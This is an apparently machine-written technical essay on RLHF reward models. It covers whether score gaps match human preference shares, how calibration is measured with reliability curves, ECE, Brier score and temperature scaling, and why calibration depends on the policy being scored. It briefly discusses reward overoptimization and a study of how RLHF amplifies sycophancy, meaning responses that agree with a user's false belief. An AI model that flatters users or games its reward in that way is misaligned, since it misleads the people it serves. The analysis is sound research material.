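# Calibration of reward-model scores to human preference strength, and its dependence on the policy that wrote the responses

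## What a reward score claims about human preference

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the score. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, so that the response people tend to choose gets the higher score. They then use the scores to improve a language model, because paying people to judge every response during training would cost far too much. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

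The method in its present form was first used on tasks that didn't involve language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's choices between pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They call the reward model a "preference model", as some papers still do. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks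 with checkable answers, and describes its role as teaching subtle preferences, largely about style, that are hard to quantify.

### From choices to scores

To collect preference data, developers have the policy write two responses to a prompt. A person reads both and picks one, and the developers store the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In the Anthropic project, the two responses sometimes came from different models. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number.

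The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the difference between two strengths fixes how often one item beats the other. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

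A score gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 0.5 predicts that people choose A 62% of the time, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Negative gaps mirror these figures, so a gap of −1 predicts 27%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 2.7.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. It minimizes a loss, which for each stored pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model scores A above B by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. Widening the gap to 2 cuts the first loss to 0.13 but raises the second to 2.13. When 73% of judgments favor A, the average loss is about 0.61 at a gap of 0.5, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.66 at a gap of 2. The average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability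 for A matches the share of judgments that favor A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and early projects measured how often they do. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. A reward model that predicted a near-certain preference on every pair would overstate how often annotators agree, even if it always picked the response most of them preferred.

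The formula remains an assumption about how people choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not assume that human values are literally a single number. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters make some errors however obvious the better option is. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in scores. The loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, which is also the standard one in Lambert's textbook, has no such cap, and a gap of 6 gives a predicted probability of 99.8%.

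### What a shift leaves alone and a change of scale does not

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Scores of 3 and 2 predict 73%, and so do scores of 103 and 102. A single score therefore doesn't correspond to a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point to warn against reading a high score as confidence that a response is correct. Strictly, the gap between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that one is better, although Stiennon and colleagues describe their reward model's score for a single summary this way. After training, they also shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, which left the gaps unchanged.

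Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each, in which a developer wants to keep the five best responses for further training. Taking the best response for each prompt compares only scores for the same prompt, whose differences the loss constrains. Taking the top five overall also compares scores across prompts, and it selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would put all four of its responses in the top five without changing any predicted preference. The loss does not require scores to be comparable across prompts, though a trained network's scores may still be.

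Multiplying every score by a positive constant keeps the order of the responses but changes every prediction except an even split. If a developer doubles every score, gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 1, 2 and 4, and the predictions move from 62%, 73% and 88% to 73%, 88% and 98%. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy. This is sensible for a learning algorithm, but the gaps between rescaled rewards can no longer be read as log-odds.

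The scale of reward scores matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N, a developer draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores counts. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy. The average of that logarithm over the trained policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. Doubling all the scores shifts the optimum of this objective exactly as halving β would. An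 inflated scale therefore moves the optimal policy further from the starting policy, whether or not human preferences are strong enough to justify it.

Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward but said they had "no good reason" for this beyond prior practice and simplicity. They suspected that penalizing bad responses more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

Scores also convert to Elo, the chess rating system, which researchers use to rank language models by their win rates. In Elo, the predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is a model's rating minus its opponent's. (Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which is correct if D is the opponent's rating minus the model's.) Setting this equal to the Bradley-Terry formula gives D = 400/ln(10) × gap, so a score gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, a gap of 0.5 about 87, and a gap of 2 about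 347.

Bai and colleagues call win fractions, Elo scores and reward-model scores conceptually interchangeable. That holds for a single pair of responses, but an average score gap doesn't convert directly to an average win rate. If a new policy scores 4 points higher than the old one on half the prompts and 2 points lower on the other half, the average gap is 1, which would convert to a 73% win rate and 174 Elo points. But the predicted win rates on the two halves are 98% and 12%, which average to about 55%.

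### Two senses of preference strength

"Preference strength" can mean preference share, the fraction of human judgments that favor one response over the other. It can also mean preference intensity, how much better a single rater finds one response, for example "slightly" or "much" better.

The share of raters who prefer a response does not determine how strongly they prefer it. If two responses are identical except for one misspelled word, nearly everyone may choose the clean version but call the difference trivial, so the share is close to 100% and the intensity is low. If raters compare a bland reply with a joke that half of them love and the other half find offensive, the share may be 50% with high intensity on both sides.

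Raters can report how strongly they prefer one option if asked. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had people enter a value between 0 and 1 to record how much better the preferred clip was. Lambert describes five-point scales for language data that run from A being much better, through a tie, to B being much better, and eight-point scales that rule out ties. He says the most common practice is to discard preference strength and keep only which response won. Bai and colleagues recorded preference strength, dropped comparisons at the weakest level, and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. This removed close calls, so a reward model trained on the remaining data learns frequencies from pairs on which the rater had a clearer view.

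The standard loss captures only the preference share, so it treats a choice the rater felt strongly about the same as one the rater nearly made the other way. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) presents this as a limitation of the Bradley-Terry loss, because a reward model should also capture the distance in quality between two responses. This criticism is correct about intensity, but the loss does reflect how strongly raters agree, because disagreement narrows the score gap, as the 73% case showed. If the model is accurate, a wide gap means that almost everyone would choose the same response, though they may not care much about the choice.

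### Calibration and ranking accuracy

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match the observed preference shares at every level of prediction. When a calibrated model's scores for two responses differ by about 1, people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and when the scores differ by about 2, they choose it about 88% of the time. A model is overconfident when its predicted probabilities are more extreme than the observed shares, and underconfident when they are less extreme.

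Ranking accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher, regardless of the size of the gap. Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in calibration. For example, two reward models could score 300 pairs, split into three equal groups, and order every pair the same way, but with gaps three times as large in the "wide" model as in the "narrow" one.

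| Group of 100 pairs | People who choose the higher-scoring response | Narrow model: gap and prediction | Wide model: gap and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 62% | 0.5, 62% | 1.5, 82% |
| Clearer | 73% | 1, 73% | 3, 95% |
| Clearest | 88% | 2, 88% | 6, 99.8% |

Both models have a ranking accuracy of 74%, and both would always select the same response in best-of-N. The narrow model is calibrated, but the wide model predicts that people will agree with its ranking 92% of the time on average, which is 18 points too high. The Bradley-Terry loss averages 0.54 for the narrow model and 0.78 for the wide one. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so by this measure the wide model is worse than that, despite its respectable ranking accuracy.

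Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the response on the left. If the order of presentation is random, people will choose that response half of the time, so the predictions are calibrated even though they can't be used to rank responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and the behavior of the resulting policy as separate checks, and this example suggests why none of them can replace the others. Researchers usually plot calibration as a reliability curve or summarize it as a single number, the expected calibration error.

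### Where the policy comes in

Calibration is an average over a set of responses, so it depends on the policy that wrote them. Suppose a reward model assigns a gap of 1 to many pairs, half of them pairs of short responses and half pairs of long ones. People prefer the higher-scored response in 80% of the short pairs and 66% of the long pairs. The overall rate is 73%, exactly as the gap predicts, so the model passes a calibration test. If a new policy writes only long responses, the same gap still predicts 73% but people agree only 66% of the time. The reward model is now overconfident, though its parameters haven't changed. A reward model is therefore calibrated or miscalibrated only on responses from a given source to a given range of prompts. Bai and colleagues placed this condition on their trust in the scores, which they thought faithful "at least on-distribution with the training set".

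A response is on-policy if the policy being trained or evaluated wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes a looser usage for preference data, in which "on-policy" covers the whole current family of models. Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts or responses a reward model was trained on and those it now scores. Reinforcement learning causes this shift by design, because its purpose is to change what the policy writes. One reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for their KL penalty is that it keeps the policy from writing summaries too different from those in the reward model's training data. Overoptimization is training or selecting so hard on reward-model scores that the scores rise while true preference stalls or falls. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation of what people want.

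## How calibration is measured

Researchers measure calibration using human choices that were not used to train the reward model. They collect pairs of responses, ask people which one they prefer, and score both responses with the reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response. One person's choice can't show whether a prediction of 75% was right, so researchers sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability. They compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of choices that favored the higher-scoring response.

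### The reliability curve and expected calibration error

Suppose people judge 1,000 pairs of responses, and the reward model's predictions fall into three bins. Each prediction is the probability that people choose the higher-scoring response, so none is below 50%.

| Pairs | Prediction | Observed share | Prediction after dividing all gaps by 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 57% | 56.3% |
| 350 | 75% | 68% | 66.5% |
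| 250 | 92% | 80% | 82.1% |

A reliability curve plots the observed share against the prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here they lie below it, and they fall further below as the predictions become more extreme, which is the usual picture of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It averages the distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs:

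ECE = 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 12 = 6.65 percentage points

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used ECE as its main measure for image and document classifiers. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE of 6.65 points. The curve shows direction but, as Guo and colleagues point out, not how many cases each point represents. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, shades each bar in its plots by the number of cases in the bin.

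The analyst also has to decide which response in a pair counts as A. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses the larger of the two predicted probabilities. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, but only the upper five can be filled because the larger of two probabilities is always at least 0.5. *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed to match. An overconfident model's curve then runs above the diagonal on the left half of the plot and below it on the right half. The two conventions give the same ECE if their bins match. Always subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, which the layout of preference datasets makes easy to do, is a mistake because response A then wins 100% of the time at every predicted probability.

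### Temperature and Platt scaling

The last column of the table shows the predictions after dividing the score gaps by 1.6. For example, a prediction of 92% corresponds to a gap of 2.44, which shrinks to 1.53 and predicts 82.1%. The calculation treats every pair as if it were at its bin's average. The differences between the predicted and observed shares fall to 0.7, 1.5 and 2.1 points, and ECE falls to about 1.3 points. Ranking accuracy stays at 66.6% because every gap keeps its sign.

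This correction is temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. Analysts usually choose it by minimizing the log loss on a set of labeled pairs, which for these 1,000 pairs gives about 1.65. Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

Setting b to 0 and a to 1 divided by the temperature gives temperature scaling. A nonzero b is awkward for preferences because two responses with equal scores no longer get 50% each, and the predictions for A over B and for B over A no longer add up to 100%. It makes sense, however, if raters tend to favor the response they read first and the analyst computes score gaps in reading order.

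Dividing by a single scale can't correct every calibration curve. After the division, the example model is slightly underconfident in the two lower bins and still overconfident in the top one.

The scale must be fitted on different pairs from those used to test it. Histogram binning, another method that Guo and colleagues describe, shows why. It replaces each prediction with the observed share in its bin, so here it would change 60%, 75% and 92% to 57%, 68% and 80%. ECE on these same pairs would then be exactly zero, however noisy the observed shares were. Fitting one number can also make ECE too low, though by less than fitting three. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a and b on half of a benchmark's pairs and computed ECE on the other half.

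Even with a proper split, ECE after scaling measures something different from ECE on the raw gaps. A model whose gaps are all ten times too wide can do as well after scaling as one whose gaps were right from the start. This difference matters in reinforcement learning because the size of the raw scores affects how far the policy moves.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the training, fitting and test data come from one distribution. That assumption does not hold when a scale fitted on one policy's responses is applied to another's. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses a single scale to convert score differences from a language-model judge into probabilities of human votes. The method requires no human votes on the model being evaluated, so it relies on a scale learned from other models' responses also being accurate for the new model.

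### Brier score and log loss

A model that gives every response the same score can have an ECE of zero, so researchers often report a measure that also depends on how well the predictions separate the pairs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a person prefers one response and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose that response and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on held-out pairs. Lower is better for both measures, and both are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true preference share.

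In the example, dividing the gaps by 1.6 lowers the Brier score from 0.220 to 0.214 and the log loss from 0.641 to 0.618. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.250 and 0.693. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared distance from the diagonal, which the division cuts from about 0.006 to 0.0002. The second stays at 0.214 and is smaller the further the observed shares lie from 50%. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by matching its probabilities more closely to the observed shares or by better separating lopsided pairs from close calls.

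Neither measure isolates calibration, because a reward model that sorts pairs well may beat a better calibrated one on both. The pairs also limit how good a score can be. If a policy writes responses so similar that people split evenly on every pair, even a perfect reward model can't get a Brier score below 0.25, so a higher Brier score on that policy's responses would not be evidence against the reward model.

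The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. When a model gives 99.8% to the response that the rater rejects, the squared error is just under 1 but the log loss is about 6. A few careless labels can therefore dominate the log loss of a model with wide score gaps. Guo and colleagues also showed that log loss can get worse while accuracy improves, as happened on test images late in the training of one image classifier, when its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports both measures alongside ECE to check that its findings don't depend on the choice of metric.

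### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Merging the rescaled model's three bins into one lowers its ECE from 1.3 points to 0.3, because the underconfidence in the lower bins offsets the overconfidence in the top one. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can hide each other in this way. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that, with 15 equal-width bins, most predictions of some image networks fell in one or two bins, which made ECE too low. Adding bins reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases in each, so the observed shares become noisier.

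Noise raises ECE because a chance deviation in either direction counts as error. With bins as large as those in the example, each observed share has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 2 points. The rescaled model's ECE of 1.3 points is therefore not evidence of remaining miscalibration. The original 12-point error in the top bin is nearly five standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

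Chance inflates ECE more on smaller test sets. If 200 pairs were spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 7 points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that with 200 samples, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the predictions were distributed. The bias was larger for better calibrated models. When selecting reward models, *RewardUQ* kept only settings with an ECE below 5 points on about 1,000 validation pairs. If those pairs filled ten bins evenly, a perfectly calibrated model would show about 3 points by chance alone.

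Statisticians have proposed several ways to address the bias in ECE estimates. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimizes their bound on the bias, for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the predictions and measures on held-out data how much it helps, so a poor fit makes the estimate too low instead of too high. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of squared ECE can have a finite-sample guarantee without assumptions about the data. A simple safeguard is to simulate choices from the model's own predictions many times, recompute ECE each time, and check whether the observed ECE is unusual among the simulated values.

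### Ties, single labels and known answers

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, but raters often want to call one. Suppose the reward model predicts 60% for A on 100 pairs, and raters choose A in 50, choose B in 30 and call 20 a tie. If the analyst drops the ties, A's share is 62.5% and the reward model looks slightly underconfident. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60%, which matches the prediction. Counting only outright wins gives 50%, and the reward model looks overconfident. Kargi and Salinas count ties as half, following the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Researchers need to use the same rule for every policy they compare, because a policy whose responses closely resemble one another will produce more ties.

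Many datasets have one judgment per pair, which is enough to estimate a bin's average but not to support claims about any one pair. In the example, the 400 single judgments in the lowest bin give its 57% a standard error of 2.5 points. The same 57% would arise if people split 57 to 43 on every pair, or if they favored the higher-scoring response 97% of the time on half the pairs and 17% of the time on the other half. Researchers need many repeated judgments per pair to tell these cases apart. If the true share for a pair is 73%, the standard error of the estimate is 14 points with ten judgments and about 4 points with a hundred.

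Some studies measure calibration on benchmarks with a designated right answer. Peng and colleagues used RM-Bench, which pairs a response marked correct with one marked worse. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses, and left out the ties category because it has no single best answer.

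On a correctness benchmark, a prediction of 75% means that the reward model should be right about 75% of the time. Suppose it predicts 75% on 100 pairs of mathematical solutions and picks the correct one in 75 of them. It is calibrated, yet competent raters might favor the correct solution almost unanimously on all 100. The remaining 25% reflects the model's errors, not disagreement among people. On a question of taste, the same prediction could mean that a quarter of raters prefer the other response. A low ECE on a correctness benchmark is good evidence that the model's predictions match its accuracy, but weak evidence that they match how raters divide, because the benchmark's designers had reason to avoid pairs on which people disagree.

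### One ECE for several policies

Pooling pairs from different policies can hide differences in calibration between those policies. In the example, the 350 pairs with a prediction of 75% had an observed share of 68%. Half of those pairs could come from an old policy, with people agreeing 75% of the time, and half from a new one, with people agreeing 61% of the time. The pooled error would still be 7 points, but the prediction would be accurate for the old policy and 14 points too high for the new one. Rescaling the prediction to 66.5% would bring it close to the pooled share and reduce the error for the new policy to 5.5 points, but it would make the prediction 8.5 points too low for the old policy.

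Errors can also cancel completely, as they did between short and long responses in the earlier example. The same can happen across prompt types, for instance when a reward model underestimates preference strength on coding questions and overestimates it on creative writing.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines the calibration of a language-model judge, used in place of human raters, to a human population under a particular distribution of pairs. Even if the judge's errors do not bias a reward model under that distribution, they can bias it when researchers select different pairs for labeling.

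### Calibration as rank within a policy

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in another sense. It defines a response's calibrated reward as the fraction of a chosen reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. A response that outscores 90 of 100, with no ties, has a calibrated reward of 0.9. This transformation preserves the order of the responses. If there are no ties, it also spreads the reference policy's responses evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores.

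To test for miscalibration in this sense, they drew 100 responses from the reference policy to each of 10 random test prompts, scored them with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and plotted the scores against their ranks. Perfect calibration would have put the points on the diagonal. On most prompts the points were far from it, by an amount that varied with the prompt. The section's heading, "Reward models are typically miscalibrated", is a broad claim to base on one reward model and ten prompts. More importantly here, the test involves no human choices, so it can't show whether score gaps overstate or understate human agreement.

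A reward model can be calibrated in either sense without being calibrated in the other. If most of a policy's responses are about equally good and a few are very good or very bad, accurate scores will bunch in the middle. Ranks are evenly spaced by construction, so a reward model whose score gaps are exactly right would fail the rank test. Doubling every score of such a model makes its predictions wrong but doesn't change the ranks.

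Rank-based calibration depends on the policy by definition, because the policy supplies the responses used for comparison. Suppose a response outscores 90% of the reference policy's responses, and training then improves the policy until half of its responses score higher than that one. The response's calibrated reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though its score and people's opinion of it haven't changed. When calibration is measured against preference shares, the policy can affect it only through the pairs it contributes to the average, and researchers have to test whether it does.

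### A test of policy dependence

To test directly whether calibration depends on the policy, researchers freeze one reward model and have several policies respond to the same prompts. The same pool of raters judges pairs from every policy, under the same instructions and the same rule for ties, without knowing which policy wrote what. Researchers then draw a reliability curve for each policy, using the same bins. If a score gap of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement on one policy's responses and 64% on another's, changes in the reward model or the labeling can't explain the difference.

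Comparing curves is safer than comparing ECEs, because ECE also depends on how many pairs fall in each bin. Suppose a new policy has the same observed shares as the worked example but puts 100, 350 and 550 pairs in the three bins instead of 400, 350 and 250. Its ECE is 9.35 points instead of 6.65, only because it produces more pairs with wide score gaps, where this reward model was already least well calibrated.

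To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two policies in a bin where people agree about 70% of the time, researchers need roughly 1,300 labeled pairs per policy in that bin alone. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 330 per policy.

LeVine and colleagues carried out part of this design. They froze one reward model and measured its accuracy and ECE as they translated the text or randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words. But they kept the human labels from the original English summaries, and acknowledge that it is unclear whether those labels still hold for heavily scrambled text. To test dependence on the policy, researchers need new human choices between responses that each policy wrote.

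## Theory: what comparisons reveal about strength, and why the policy matters

### When the loss produces calibrated gaps

Suppose people choose response A over response B with true probability p, and the reward model predicts q. The expected Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which, as the 73% case showed, is lowest when q = p. At any other prediction, the loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, the same measure that RLHF uses to compare two policies. If people choose A 88% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the excess is about 0.07.

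Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected loss over a dataset is a constant plus an average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Minimizing the expected loss therefore gives calibrated gaps if some set of scores reproduces the true choice probabilities and the reward model can represent those scores. Developers also need enough data for the average loss on their sample to approximate the expected loss, and training must find the minimum. Even then, calibration is guaranteed only for pairs that have some chance of appearing in the data.

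Such scores exist exactly when every response has a positive strength and the odds of A over B equal A's strength divided by B's. Pukdee and colleagues connect this condition, the Bradley-Terry model, to how the data arise. The model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, each from its own distribution. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a chosen response to its probability as a rejected one. Conversely, whenever the model holds, some independent process would produce the same preferences, but the actual process need not be independent. They treat it as a warning sign when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, but such dependence doesn't prove that the model fails. A dataset that compared only A with B and C with D would be far from independent, yet some set of scores would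 fit any preference shares short of unanimity.

A reward model that can't match every pair may still be calibrated on average. A network with a linear output layer can multiply all its scores by a constant, so at the minimum no such rescaling lowers the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to the scale to zero gives

average of [gap × (outcome − predicted probability)] = 0,

where the gap is the higher score minus the lower one, and the outcome is 1 if people choose the higher-scoring response and 0 otherwise. Overconfidence at some gap sizes must therefore balance underconfidence at others, with wide gaps counting for more. With unlimited data and complete training, a reward model can't be overconfident at every gap size on its own training distribution. If a test shows that it is, the likely causes are limited data, incomplete training or a difference between the training pairs and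 the test pairs.

### Near-unanimous labels

The score gap that matches a preference share grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. It is 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. If ten raters all choose A, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, even though a true share of 75% would produce ten out of ten about 6% of the time. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. A network flexible enough to fit each label separately can therefore keep lowering its training loss by widening gaps, even where people would split 60 to 40. In practice, regularization, early stopping or a limit on what the network can fit stops the gaps from widening, but none of these measures how strongly people agree.

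Some datasets have unanimous labels by design. The theory in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) assumes a hidden reward that always decides which response wins. When the data pair the best of N responses with the worst, or with a random other response, the chosen response is always better. No finite scores then minimize the loss unless something bounds them, so the bound determines the size of the score gaps.

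Perfectly consistent choices reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this for sequential tasks with an example. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should take the safe option. In both cases, a person who always picks the better outcome ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so no number of these comparisons can show whether the agent should gamble.

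Variation in people's choices supplies the missing information. If people chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values divided by 10 as scores, they would choose the win over the safe option 75% of the time when the win is worth 11 and 71% of the time when it is worth 9. Cleaning a dataset until its labels never conflict removes this information.

### Preferences that do not add up

Because each response has a single score, the gaps between scores must add up. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 4 above C, and the model predicts that people choose A over C 98% of the time. People's actual choices may not fit this pattern. Suppose they choose A over B, B over C and A over C 88% of the time each, and the dataset has the same number of comparisons for each pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit has gaps of about 1.47, 1.47 and 2.93, which give predictions of 81%, 81%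 and 95%. These are 7 points too low for the two neighboring pairs and 7 points too high for A over C.

The problem is worse when preferences form a true cycle. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A 88% of the time each, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. When the responses in each pair are presented in random order, these predictions pass a calibration test even though each is off by 38 percentage points.

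More data can't fix this kind of misfit. Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 items and built two sets of preferences, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores had approached those best-fitting scores in both sets, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The larger error was still falling slowly, so it would probably level off somewhat below 6.6 points.

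Differences between raters can cause the same problem even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses A and B, and the gap in favor of A is +3 in one group and −1 in the other. The groups choose A 95% and 27% of the time, so the pooled share is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. The mean gap is 1, which would predict 73%. A reward model that outputs 0.45 is calibrated to the preference share but understates the average strength of preference.

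The two measures can even rank the two responses in opposite orders. If 60% of raters have a gap of +2 and 40% have a gap of −4, raters choose A 54% of the time, but the mean gap is −0.4.

The first group places a new response, C, 3 above A, and the second group places it 1 below A. The pooled share for C over A is again 61%. Adding the two pooled gaps of 0.45 gives a gap of 0.90 between C and B, which predicts a share of 71% for C over B. But the first group almost always chooses C over B and the second does so only 12% of the time, so the true pooled share is 56%. This error grows as a policy further exaggerates a quality that divides raters.

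Averaging over responses also hides preference strength. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares responses that agree with a user's false belief with responses that correct it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, agreeing responses have the higher average score if and only if the log odds in their favor, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose raters prefer nine agreeing responses to a correction 60% of the time and a tenth only 1% of the time. The agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons on average, but their mean score is slightly below the correction's because the one near-unanimous loss outweighs the nine mild wins in log odds.

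If the model doesn't fit exactly, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee the sign only when the average log odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 5 percentage points, the threshold is 0.56 if probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, but 5.1 if they can reach 1% and 99%. The threshold is higher in the second case because a small error in probability can produce a very large error in the score gap when preferences are nearly unanimous.

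### How the choice of comparisons changes the gaps

When no set of scores fits all the preferences, the best fit depends on which pairs the data include, even if people's preferences stay the same. In the earlier example, people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 88% of the time each. If the data include no comparisons between A and C, the fitted gap between A and B is 2, which is correct, but the model predicts 98% for A over C. If the data include all three pairs equally often, the gap between A and B falls to 1.47. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, it falls to about 1, and the model predicts 73% for A over B.

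Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found a large distortion in a different kind of model, a language model that assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube. A simulated judge picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to the real one. An outcome that never happens can win such a comparison by resembling one that does, so the Bradley-Terry optimum gives it a positive probability. Before Bradley-Terry training, the model's error in the probability of a hazard was 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Afterwards, the model placed 33 to 43 percentage points of probability on outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variants of a situation. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule left at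 most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

The experiment involved no human raters and no reward model. Its judge chose the closer outcome, whereas the probabilities were supposed to represent how often each outcome happens. A reward model that only has to predict comparisons avoids that mismatch, but its optimum still depends on the distribution of candidates as well as on the judge. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues for raters whose choices depend on something the model can't observe, such as which of two groups they belong to. If the data compare uniformly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average probability of winning, not by their average utility. In the robot study, which drew candidates mostly from the model's own predictions, the optimum differed from even that ranking in 107 of 153 situations. However, the total probability on outcomes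 that never happened stayed between 37.8 and 39.1 points at the optimum across candidate distributions.

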